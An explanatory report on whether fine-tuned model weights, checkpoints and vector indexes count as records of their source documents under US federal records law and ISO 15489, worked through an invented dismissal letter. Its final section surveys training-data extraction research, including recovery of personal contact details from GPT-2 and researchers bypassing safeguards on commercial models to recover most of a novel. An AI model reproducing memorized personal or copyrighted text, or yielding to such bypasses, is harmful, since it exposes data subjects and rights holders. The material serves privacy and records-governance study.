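# Should trained model weights and vector indexes be treated as records of their source data?

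## What do a trained model and a vector index keep from their source documents?

Records management is the work of deciding which documents an organisation keeps, for how long, and what happens to them afterwards. Its rules were developed for paper files, and they assume that a person can find a document and destroy it when its term ends. Many organisations now feed their files into language models and vector indexes, both of which can outlive the source documents. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A vector index is a searchable store that gives each passage of text an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to passages on similar subjects. When a document reaches the end of its term, someone has to decide whether the model and the index count as records or copies of it, and so whether they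 must be destroyed too. That decision depends first on what each of them keeps from the document.

### From a page of text to a set of weights

Before a model can learn from a document, such as a letter dismissing an employee, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), from the conference of Germany's data-protection authorities (DSK), compares this step to using a dictionary and treats the token sequence as merely a compressed form of the text. A tokenised copy of the letter is therefore still a copy. *RAG-Systeme* (2025), a set of slides from the data-protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein (ULD), gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, so a one-page letter of 2,000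 characters comes to about 500 tokens.

Training is a long series of guesses and corrections. The model receives the opening of a passage and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Suppose the letter reads "Your employment ends on 31 March" and the model, having seen the first two words, gives "ends" a probability p of 2 per cent. The training software scores the guess with a quantity called the loss, L = −ln p, which here is about 3.9. It then works out for each weight w how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

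w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the model then gives "ends" a probability of 5 per cent, the loss has fallen to about 3.0. (The percentages are invented but the arithmetic is real, though working systems use refined versions of the update rule.) The software repeats this for the other tokens in the letter and for every other document in the training set.

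Training does not reserve any weight for a particular document. Each prediction uses a large share of the weights, so each correction changes a large share of them. A correction usually averages the errors from a whole batch of passages, and the next batch changes the same weights again. If the learning rate η is constant, a finished weight equals its starting value minus η times the sum of all the averaged corrections. That sum does not preserve the individual corrections, just as a bank balance does not preserve the individual deposits. There is also far more training text than there are weights. In their presentation *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), who work for Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, put the training text of Meta's Llama 3-70B at 15 trillion tokens. The model has about 70 billion weights, so there are more than 200 tokens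 of text for each weight.

A model can retain text from a source document without storing it as a separate record. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, accepted that models "usually do not contain records that may be directly isolated or linked", but warned that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and may come out again. A sentence can be spread over millions of numbers and still appear word for word when somebody types the right opening. This is called memorization, and how often it happens has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the mechanism alone.

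### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first and longest round of training, uses an enormous body of general text, and for most organisations someone else has done it. Fine-tuning is a further round on a smaller collection. It uses the same arithmetic but starts from weights that already produce fluent language. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) explains that fine-tuning does not need the original training data. A company can therefore take a supplier's finished model and train it further on its own correspondence without seeing what the supplier used.

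Pretraining and fine-tuning pose different problems for a records officer. A company that buys a pretrained model will seldom know whether a given document went into it, but a company that fine-tunes a model chooses the files itself and can keep a list of them. A letter of 500 tokens would be one part in 30 billion of a pretraining set the size of Llama 3's, but one part in 20,000 of a fine-tuning set of ten million tokens, a plausible size for one department's files. Fine-tuning also often goes over the same material several times. The letter therefore has far more influence on the final weights in fine-tuning, though the model will not necessarily reproduce it.

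Organisations often fine-tune a model more to change how it writes than to add knowledge. The DSK cites advice from the Fraunhofer institute IESE that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts, though it can help with a style of answer or attention to particular details. But correctly predicting the dismissed employee's surname lowers the training loss, just as correctly predicting "Yours sincerely" does. A team that wanted only the tone of its old letters has still trained the model on the names, dates and reasons in them, unless it removed those first.

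Fine-tuning may produce a complete new set of weights or an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights. The team trains the adapter without changing the supplier's weights and can store it as a separate file.

### From the same page to a vector index

Indexing the letter begins with chunking, which means cutting it into passages. The crudest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which the DSK notes can break up the meaning. Another method uses a language model to find natural breaks in the text. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, large chunks blur the central point of a passage and small ones damage its meaning. The dismissal letter might yield three chunks: an opening with the employee's name and the date, a middle part giving the reasons, and a close explaining the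 right of appeal.

An embedding model, itself usually a trained language model, then converts each chunk into a vector. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The chunk with the reasons becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a passage from the canteen menu becomes (0.96, −0.28). When a member of staff asks why the night supervisor lost his job, the same model converts the question into (0.8, 0.6). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length one, this is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The reasons score 0.96 against the question and the menu scores 0.60, so the search finds the letter even if the letter never uses the words "lost his job".

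Nobody can read a vector, so the index stores it with the chunk or with a link to the chunk. The DSK's glossary describes a typical entry as the chunk, its token sequence and its vector. Such an entry holds the text twice, apart from anything the vector might reveal. A well-kept index also records a document identifier. The chunk with the reasons can describe eleven days of absence without naming the employee, so a search for the name would miss it, but the identifier ties it to the letter.

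In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever selects the chunks nearest to the question. Often a second model re-ranks them, and the system then fetches the original passages through the index, as Mu and colleagues describe. The system adds these passages to the prompt with the question, and a language model uses them to write the answer. The DSK stresses that the system assembles this enlarged prompt afresh each time and that the prompt does not change the model. It adds that an administrator can update or delete index entries directly, and can restrict them to staff in certain roles. Neither is possible for something a model has absorbed in training, because the weights contain no separate entry to delete or restrict.

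### The vocabulary of records management

A record is recorded information that someone keeps, or should keep, as evidence of an activity or for the information it contains. For example, a signed delivery note is a record because it is evidence that the goods arrived. Legal definitions vary, but this one is enough for most of what follows. Here, "source record" means an original document used to train a model or build an index. A "derivative record" is a record made from another record, such as an extract from meeting minutes. The term describes how the two records are related and has no statutory force.

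A retention schedule is the approved list of how long each type of record is kept and what happens to it then. The Society of American Archivists' entry *retention schedule* notes that schedules usually cover records by series, not document by document, so one line might read "supplier invoices: six years, then destroy". Carrying out that final step is called disposition. It usually means destruction, but it can also mean a transfer, as when a town council sends its old minute books to the county archive. The University of Oregon's records glossary defines destruction as eliminating records "beyond any possible reconstruction". A shredder can meet that standard, but the standard is hard to apply to a set of weights.

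A legal hold suspends the routine disposal of records. If a customer slips on a shop's wet floor and threatens to sue, the shop must keep the cleaning rota that it would otherwise have thrown away at the end of the month. The US Department of Energy's *Litigation Hold* applies the suspension to every disposition action on the affected records. Under the Society of American Archivists' entry *destruction suspension*, the duty begins once a lawsuit can reasonably be expected, even without official notice.

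Provenance is the documented origin and history of a thing. The Society of American Archivists includes under the term who created or received an item and who has had custody of it since. For an old photograph, it might be a note of who took it and which office kept it before the archive did. For a model, it would include the list of files in the training set.

### The dismissal letter

From here on, the example is an invented company with a realistic problem. The company dismissed an employee and put the dismissal letter in his personnel file. Under its retention schedule, it must destroy such letters seven years after the case closes. In the fifth year, it loaded its personnel files into a staff search index of the kind described above. Some months later, it used the same files to fine-tune an internal model that drafts correspondence for managers.

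Seven years is a realistic retention period. For US federal agencies, the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 2.3* (2024) requires case files on the removal of employees to be destroyed between four and seven years after the case closes. Each agency picks one period within that range for all such files. Many other items in the schedule allow agencies to keep records longer for business use, but this one does not. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 2.3, Employee Relations Records* (2024) confirms that an agency wanting more time would need its own schedule. An agency must therefore keep the files for the period it chose and then destroy every copy, so it misses the deadline if it overlooks one.

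On the due date the company's records officer shreds the paper letter and deletes the scan. Before she does so, the letter or something derived from it exists in all these places:

| Place | What is there | Readable as text? |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel file | The letter and its scan | Yes |
| Stray copies | Attachments in a manager's mailbox, a payroll folder | Yes |
| Indexing workspace | Text extracted from the scan before chunking | Yes |
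| Search index | Chunks, token sequences, vectors, document identifier; often a keyword index too | Yes, apart from the vectors |
| Search logs and caches | Questions, retrieved passages, answers that quote the letter | Yes |
| Fine-tuning dataset | A cleaned or reformatted copy, and a tokenised version | Yes, once decoded |
| Fine-tuned weights or adapter | The letter's share in the corrections | No, though text may come out in answers |
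| Checkpoints | Snapshots of the weights saved during training, often with running averages of recent corrections | No, with the same reservation |
| Copies of the model | Versions on other servers, compressed versions, later models trained from this one | No, with the same reservation |
| Backups | Duplicates of any of the above | As for the original |

The table omits two components because they did not change. The embedding model processed the letter without learning from it, and the supplier's original weights, if the company kept them separately, date from before the fine-tuning. Checkpoints are easy to overlook because engineers save them so that an interrupted run can resume, and may then leave them on a disk for years. The State Archives of North Carolina describes backups as duplicates held off site in case the originals are lost or damaged, and restoring a backup from the night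 before the deletion would also restore the letter.

### Two questions in one

The fine-tuned model may be a record in two senses. It may be a record of the company's own activity, because the company built it and managers sent letters that it drafted. It may also be a record of what the dismissal letter said. Schellenberg (1956), in *Informational Values*, a bulletin of the US National Archives, distinguished the evidence that records give about the body that made them from the information they hold about the people and things it dealt with. Under US federal law, material can qualify as a record either as evidence of government activity or for the informational value of its data, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum of August 2026.

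The Society of American Archivists quotes Schellenberg's caution that the two values "are not mutually exclusive", but either can be present without the other. Even if no one could get a word of the letter out of the model, the model would still show how the company wrote to its staff in those years, and a tribunal examining a later dismissal might well want it. A forgotten copy of the search index on a contractor's laptop shows almost nothing about how the company worked, but it contains the whole letter.

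Schellenberg thought that printed census tables met most scholars' needs, but that a scholar tracing families by name had to go back to the original schedules, the sheets that list each person. A model that has learned only how dismissal letters generally read resembles the tables, while one that can reproduce a particular employee's name and the reasons for his dismissal has kept something closer to a person's entry in the schedules.

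The two questions also point towards different treatment when the letter is due for destruction. If the model is a record of the company's activity, it needs its own retention period, which may run well past the letter's seven years. To the extent that it is a record of what the letter said, keeping it that long defeats the purpose of destroying the letter on schedule.

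## Does records law treat weights or indexes as records, and of what?

US federal records law gives an agency good grounds to treat a model it has fine-tuned as a record of the agency's activity, but has no settled rule on whether the model is also a record of the documents it was trained on. The case for treating a search index as a record of its source documents is stronger, because the index holds readable passages that staff use in their work. However, such an index fits poorly into archivists' existing category for indexes.

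The Federal Records Act binds only federal agencies, so suppose that a federal agency dismissed the employee, loaded his letter into its search index and fine-tuned its drafting model on the same files. Record status makes deletion harder for that agency, because it can destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but can discard non-record material without one. Calling the weights a record therefore does not by itself oblige anyone to delete them.

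### The statutory definition

The U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, in section 3301 of title 44, sets several conditions and excludes library and museum material and some duplicates. The conditions that matter here apply to the agency's model and index roughly as follows.

| Element | Fine-tuned weights | Search index |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded information in any form | Yes, numbers in a file | Yes, text and vectors |
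| Made or received by an agency | Yes, if staff or a contractor trained the model | Yes |
| Under federal law or in connection with public business | Yes, managers send the letters it drafts | Yes, staff search it at work |
| Preserved, or appropriate for preservation | Yes for the working model, doubtful for stray checkpoints | Yes while in service |
| As evidence of the agency's activities | Yes | Weakly |
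| Or for the informational value of its data | Doubtful | Yes |
| Not a duplicate preserved only for convenience | Not a duplicate | Usually passes, because it has a function of its own |

The form of the weights doesn't prevent them from being records, since the statute covers information stored digitally. Nobody can read weights directly, but the same is true of a payroll tape. In an early schedule for machine-readable records, the National Archives accepted that such files needed "electronic processing and decoding" and told agencies to schedule the documentation of that process along with them. Weights differ from a payroll tape, however, because a technician can use the tape's documentation to recover every entry, while no documentation allows anyone to recover the letters a model was trained on from its weights.

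Preservation is also easy to show for a model in daily use. The National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) counts material as preserved if the agency maintains it, whether or not it sits in a filing system. A checkpoint that an engineer left on a disk and forgot is a more doubtful case, because nobody maintains it and there may be no reason to keep it. If it is not a record, the agency can delete it at once.

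The harder question is whether the agency keeps the model as evidence or for its data. An agency keeps its drafting model to draft letters, and the model is evidence of how the agency wrote. The agency does not keep it for the facts of one dismissal, even if the model could reproduce them. But the statute also covers information "appropriate for preservation", which depends on what the agency ought to keep rather than what its staff intended. A model that held the only surviving account of an important decision might therefore qualify. That argument is weak for a routine dismissal letter with a fixed destruction date.

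An agency keeps an index for the data it holds, but the passages in it might be merely "duplicate copies of records preserved only for convenience", which would not count as records. According to the National Archives, a copy is a record if staff use it to conduct business, if it has a function that other copies lack, or if the agency posts it on a website, including an internal one. A manager who searches the index to find out why the night supervisor lost his job is using its copy of the letter for business, and the personnel file offers no comparable search. The index's copy is therefore a record in its own right. An index that one employee built for her own reference might still count as a convenience copy, though it would remain subject to legal discovery and freedom-of-information requests.

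The guide refers agencies to a general schedule that lets them dispose of electronic copies kept outside the official file, provided the copies have the same purpose as the official one. A search index has a different purpose, which makes it a record but also excludes it from this rule, the simplest one for disposing of copies.

### The international standard

The company in the original example is not subject to the Federal Records Act. It might instead follow ISO 15489-1, the International Organization for Standardization's records management standard. That standard, *Information and documentation* (2016), defines records as information "created, received and maintained as evidence and as an asset", in pursuit of legal obligations or in the transaction of business. This definition joins evidence and asset with "and", whereas the US statute accepts either evidence or informational value.

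ISO defines evidence as the documentation of a transaction, and a note to the definition adds that it must be "inviolate and complete". The index entry with the reasons for dismissal is plainly an information asset, but it is poor evidence of the dismissal because it contains only part of the letter, without the signature, and an administrator can change it. The company would not take it to a tribunal while it still had the letter.

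ISO also treats metadata, meaning data about a record's context, content and structure, as an essential part of any record. An index entry with a document identifier has some metadata, but the weights have none for any particular letter. The company can still attach a date, version number and training history to the model as a whole.

The standard's tests for authoritative records give different results for the two senses in which a model could be a record. A record is authentic if it can be proved to be what it purports to be and to come from the stated author at the stated time. It is reliable if it fully and accurately represents the facts. Suppose a manager asks the model about the night supervisor, and it produces a sentence about eleven days of absence. No one can tell from the sentence alone whether it came from the letter or the model made up a plausible reason, so the model fails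 both tests as a record of the dismissal. It could pass as a record of the company's drafting if the company stored a dated copy of the weights with a log of their use, since the company could then prove which version its managers were using in March.

A model that fails these tests can still disclose its source data, just as a photocopy with half its pages missing can disclose what the letter said without being an authoritative record. ISO's definition of destruction is more useful here, because it sets the same strict standard as the University of Oregon's glossary. On a literal reading, if somebody can reconstruct the letter from the weights or the index, the company has not finished destroying the letter, whether or not the weights or the index are records.

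### The National Archives memorandum of August 2026

Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, circulated the National Archives' guidance on AI materials on 21 August in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026). He limited it to the Federal Records Act, so it does not cover e-discovery, privacy or security. The guidance mostly concerns people using AI platforms to research a topic, summarise documents, prepare or revise a draft, or transcribe a meeting.

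Under National Archives guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. Whether the material is a record depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it, controlled it or integrated it into its own systems. In one of the guidance's two examples, an employee asks an AI platform preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes her subject and never uses the answers, so the questions and answers are probably not records. In the other, a security department captures the log of another employee's AI use for an investigation, and that log becomes a record. Under this approach, a manager's question to the search index about the night supervisor could be a record or not, depending on whether the agency later used the log.

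The guidance is more direct on models. AI software is a record if an agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or modifies a commercial product so much that "the coding is unique". Likely records include algorithms, models and code written by or for the agency, and copies of agency records used to train AI. Unmodified commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT are likely not records, and neither is purchased data that the agency must return to the vendor after training. The exclusion of commercial products matters a good deal. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reported more than 3.4 million users of AI across government in May, partly because of government-wide deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

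A fine-tuned model falls between the agency's own models and unmodified products. The better reading is that it is a record, because the guidance lists models separately from code and the agency has made something the supplier does not sell. Someone could argue that the coding is not unique, since fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its program code. An adapter is an even clearer case, because the agency made the whole file. Connecting a commercial model to a search index does not change the model, and the agency has to assess the index separately.

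The National Archives refers agencies to its general schedules for rules on disposal. These schedules cover records common to many agencies. In-house AI software, including algorithms, comes under item 012 of *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019), which covers programs developed "solely to use or maintain a master file or database". A master file is the main data that a system holds. The agency deletes the program when it has deleted the related data, or later if it still needs the program.

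Item 012 suits the search software, which has no purpose without the index. A drafting model is different because the agency never needed it to read the personnel files and can still use it to write letters after deleting them. Schedule 3.1, which includes item 012, also excludes system data and content, so the item does not apply to the weights at all if they count as data rather than software.

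The general schedules do not cover training material. The National Archives names "bodies of data managed separately for the sole purpose of training" as a gap, is considering an update, and meanwhile invites agencies to submit their own schedules. The schedule for employee relations records requires the agency in the example to destroy the dismissal file on time, but the agency may have no authority to destroy its fine-tuning dataset, which contains another copy of the letter, until it obtains a new schedule.

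The memorandum never describes a model as a record of its training data, or mentions weights, embeddings or vector indexes. It lists copies used for training and models written for an agency as separate entries, but gives no rule for what happens to a model when a training record reaches its destruction date. These omissions do not amount to a decision that models are exempt, because the National Archives was mainly answering questions about prompts and outputs, and it says that more guidance may follow. Each agency initially decides for itself what counts as a record, but under the U.S. Code a determination by the Archivist, the head of the National Archives, binds all agencies.

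### Intermediary records

Until such a determination exists, a records officer has to reason from older categories. Item 020 of the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers intermediary records. These exist solely to create a later record, and the agency does not need them to meet legal or fiscal obligations or as evidence of decision-making. The agency can destroy them once it has created or updated the final record, or once it no longer needs them for business, "whichever is later".

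The category fits the material engineers leave behind while building a model or index. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* lists files created for input into another system and scans made only to extract data as examples. Text extracted from the scan of the dismissal letter before chunking is much the same. Checkpoints also fit, if they are records at all, because they are usually made to help produce the final weights.

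The fine-tuning dataset is harder to classify. It seems to exist only to create something else, as item 020 requires, but the August memorandum uses almost the same description for data that the general schedules do not cover. Even if item 020 applied, its phrase "whichever is later" would let a team that retrains its model every year keep the dataset for as long as it keeps retraining, which could be well after the letter's own destruction date.

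The finished model and the live index are not intermediary records. A note to item 020 limits the item to copies passing between systems and excludes the system that holds the final records. The National Archives also excludes information that staff have entered into a case-tracking system from a record when the record remains a separate case file. The index relates to the personnel file in much the same way.

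Item 020 also excludes source records that an agency has digitized, which another schedule covers. When a scan replaces a paper letter as the official version, the agency can usually dispose of the paper, because the scan is authentic, reliable and complete enough to take its place. A fine-tuned model cannot replace the letter, even if it has memorized some of the wording, so the agency could not use the model to justify shredding the letter early.

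### Finding aids and indexes

A finding aid is a tool for locating records, such as a card catalogue or a register of file numbers. Under item 010 of the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 4.1* (2023), an agency can destroy indexes, lists and registers it no longer needs if the records they give access to are authorised for destruction. The item excludes anything that staff could use as "an information source apart from the related records", such as a list with an abstract of each file.

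That exclusion supplies a practical test. If the dismissal letter were deleted and a search of the index still showed why the night supervisor lost his job, the index would be more than a finding aid. An index that stores chunks of the letter's text would still contain the reasons, so item 010 does not cover it.

An index is less likely to be an independent source of information if it holds only vectors and links to the original files. Once the agency deletes a letter, the link to it stops working. Whether the vector still discloses anything depends on embedding inversion, the reconstruction of text from its embedding. If inversion works well enough, even this kind of index is an independent source.

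The finding-aid category suits weights poorly. A drafting model does not direct its user to a document, and it reproduces memorized sentences without a file number. The category also sets the agency no deadline. It takes into account whether the related records are disposable, but it allows the agency to keep the index until it is "no longer needed", which could be years after those records are gone.

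### Extracts, summaries and derived data

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 20* (2017) preserves the wording of older rules for electronic records. Later schedules have replaced those rules but describe derived files in less detail. Item 5 covered files consisting solely of records extracted from a single master file, unless the extraction changed their informational content. Chunks that repeat the dismissal letter word for word are extracts in this sense, at least if the index draws on a single system. The vectors stored beside them are not, because they are lists of numbers rather than unchanged text.

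Summaries come closer to what happens in training. Item 4 covered files that an agency made by combining "data elements or individual observations" from a single disposable master file. A table of dismissals by year would be typical. Training also combines many documents into shared numbers, but the documents often come from several systems, and a model can sometimes reproduce a whole entry, which a table of totals cannot. The old item was based on the assumption that combining entries left only totals, and that assumption needs evidence for weights.

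The current rules handle transformed data mainly by excluding it from a general schedule. Item 010 of General Records Schedule 5.2 covers transitory records, which are needed for only a short time. It does not apply to data extracts when the process "significantly changes" their content and in effect creates a new data file. Such a file needs an agency-specific schedule. Training changes the content far more than ordinary extraction does, so by analogy the weights would need an agency-specific schedule too.

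The same item excludes summaries of permanent records that have become inaccessible. The National Archives explains that it may want to take the summary if the master file is lost or corrupted. A derived file can therefore become more valuable when its source disappears. This is a reason to keep files derived from permanent records, but the dismissal letter is deleted deliberately, and keeping a file derived from it undermines the purpose of the deletion.

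Item 12 of the old Schedule 20 has the wording that best describes weights and embeddings. It covered derived data "copied, extracted, merged, and/or calculated from other data generated within the agency", and embeddings are calculated from passages and weights from a training set. But the item applied only "when the original data is retained" and only to narrow categories, such as data for a one-time analysis or for user access in place of printed reports.

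The condition about the original data made sense for a working spreadsheet, because an agency that still had the master file lost nothing by deleting a calculation it could repeat. With the dismissal letter, the source is deleted first and the calculated product remains. Item 12 permitted early deletion of the product but did not cover a product kept after its source was deleted. The item is also no longer in use. Its parts moved to Schedule 4.3, and the National Archives' *General Records Schedules (GRS)* shows that Schedules 5.1 and 5.2 replaced Schedule 4.3 in July 2017.

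### Guidance from other archives and governments

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* lists training datasets among the types of AI record, along with prompts, outputs and administrative documents, but does not name weights or embeddings. When an AI system draws on sensitive source data or generates output from it, the original sensitivity requirements continue unless someone downgrades them. An answer quoting the dismissal letter would therefore stay as restricted as the letter.

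Australian agencies set retention by the purpose, content and continuing value of each record. No principle requires an agency to destroy a system's answer when it destroys the source record behind it. Where a system makes decisions with little human oversight, the National Archives of Australia advises agencies to keep more supporting material, possibly including the prompts and sources. This is sensible in case someone later challenges a decision, but it can lead an agency to keep a source record it would otherwise have destroyed.

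The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025) gives retention periods as non-binding examples. It sorts AI systems by their likely effect on people. In its examples, an agency keeps the source data for a low-sensitivity system until business use ends, for a moderate one until a year after the agency shuts down or replaces the system, and for a high one until seven years after that point. The high category includes systems that recommend whether someone is eligible for a job.

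These periods tie retention of the source data to the life of the system. If the dismissal letter were source data for a high-sensitivity system that ran for ten years, the example schedule would keep that copy for seventeen years, long after the letter's ordinary schedule would have required its destruction. New Jersey lets agencies adapt the periods, and they should consider this conflict before copying the table.

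The guidelines also describe managing each database entry to the end of its retention period as impractical. In most cases, one period would apply to the whole database or to dated copies of it. Managing entries individually is more practical in a well-kept vector index, because an administrator can delete single entries, as the German data-protection authorities pointed out. The guidelines' advice fits weights better, since they have no entries to delete. The sample schedule lists neither weights nor embeddings, although it does call for agencies to keep files documenting changes to data sources and language models.

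The UK guidance *Using AI to manage the digital heap* helps departments use AI to find redundant, obsolete and trivial files, and requires them to record why they keep or dispose of information. A department that builds a text-storing index for this purpose makes another copy of the files it wants to dispose of. Ohio's Department of Administrative Services has an active schedule entry called *AI Strategy and Governance Repository*, but it covers strategy papers, inventories and similar documents.

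None of the US general schedules discussed above, the Australian advice or the New Jersey guidelines has an item that schedules weights or embeddings by reference to their source records. A single agency may have obtained such an item, since the National Archives accepts agency-specific schedules. The closest published rule is the US item for in-house software, which allows an agency to delete a program when its database is deleted. But that rule concerns a program that no longer has the data it was built to use, whereas a fine-tuned drafting model works just as well after the letters it was trained on are deleted.

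## How much training text can be recovered from model weights?

Under the strict definition, a record is destroyed only when nobody can reconstruct it, so the company has not finished destroying the dismissal letter if someone can recover it from the fine-tuned model. Experiments suggest that most documents in a very large training set can't be recovered, but they show that a few can. Researchers have recovered almost all of a 300-page novel from one model's weights. The risk for a particular letter depends heavily on how often its contents appeared in training and on how the company trained the model.

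### Memorization, extraction and knowledge of facts

Memorization is the encoding of particular training data in a model's weights, and extraction is getting that data out through the model's outputs. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) makes this distinction. Only memorized text can be extracted, but a model may also have memorized text that nobody has found a way to extract. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that when a model has memorized a passage, the statistical relationships in its weights are strong enough for it to generate the original.

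In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Cooper notes that researchers generally do not count shorter matches, because a model can produce a common phrase by coincidence or repeat words from the prompt. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so even if the sentence was not in its training data.

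That convention works better for novels than for personnel files. The damaging part of the dismissal letter is a name and a remark about eleven days of absence, which is far shorter than 37 words. A match that short means little without a baseline for comparison, such as how often the model produces similar details that were never in its training data.

A model can also disclose what the letter said without using its wording. If a manager asks why the night supervisor lost his job, the model might give the right reason in a new sentence, which the 50-token test would miss. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research by Sander and colleagues for the point that verbatim memorization does not necessarily predict whether someone can get the information by asking questions. Most of the experiments below measure wording, so they largely miss this kind of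 disclosure.

A model can give a correct output without having stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can add two numbers without having seen the sum before. Similarly, a model could complete "Your employment ends on 31" with "March" by guessing, since only seven months have 31 days.

### The probability of a passage

A language model usually writes by drawing each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. The chance that it continues an opening with one particular 50-token passage is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each correct token given everything before it:

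q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Small changes in the individual token probabilities greatly change their product. For simplicity, the table assumes that every correct token has the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability q of the whole passage | Runs needed for at least an even chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | about 49,000 |

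The last column comes from a second formula. If each run produces the passage with probability q, the probability that n independent runs all fail to produce it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.01, that probability is about 10 per cent for 10 runs, 50 per cent for 69 runs and 95 per cent for 300 runs.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed this measure because the older test allows only one try, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In their example from Pythia 12B, an open research model, the correct token ranked second at one point in the passage, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and then diverged from the text. Random sampling produced the whole passage with probability 16.2 per cent, or about once in six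 runs.

Anyone who has both the weights and the passage can find q by computing all 50 probabilities in one pass, without running the model thousands of times. The company could do this for each part of the dismissal letter, then repeat the calculation with the supplier's original weights to see how much difference the fine-tuning made. It would have to do so before the records officer deletes the letter, because the calculation requires the text.

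An exact-match test still undercounts, because it misses a letter reproduced with one comma out of place, which discloses just as much. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to include slightly altered versions that takes less computation. From OLMo 2 32B, another open model, the researchers could extract 1.42 per cent of the Wikipedia passages they tested word for word, and 2.57 per cent when they allowed small changes. For some passages in their experiments, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 0.85.

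### Whole books from open and commercial models

In an early demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated text from the model, selected 1,800 samples to which it assigned unusually high probability, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were verbatim copies, including one that gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the sensitive strings appeared in only one training document. Many people had assumed that a model trained on so much text, with so few passes over it, would memorize hardly any of it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) later showed that an attacker could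 recover gigabytes of training data from open models, and that ChatGPT could emit training data too.

Those experiments showed that training text could be extracted, but not how much of any particular work a model held. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models with published weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers moved a 100-token window along each book in steps of ten characters and computed q for the second half of every window. They counted a passage as extractable if q was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token.

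Most of the models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages with a q of at least 50 per cent covered 43 per cent of the Harry Potter book, compared with about 0.1 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by one of the authors suing Meta. The model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the Harry Potter book when given only its first few words.

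To rule out lucky matches, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Meta had finished training the model. In one of these, apart from the copyright notice and familiar quotations, the model's probability of reproducing even the likeliest passage was only about one in ten quadrillion. Luck therefore cannot plausibly explain the Harry Potter result. Averages are of little use to a records officer, because an average rate of 0.6 per cent was compatible with almost complete storage of one book and almost no trace of another.

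Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights private and add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. All four now have successors. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the same Harry Potter book.

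| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. The book was an extreme case, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. They recovered no text from a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

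Famous novels are a poor guide to how much of a personnel file could be recovered, because people quote and copy them all over the web, so the same sentences appear many times in pretraining data. One private letter among trillions of tokens is much less likely to be recoverable word for word, although the GPT-2 results include some recovered text that appeared in only one document.

### Room for some of the text but not all of it

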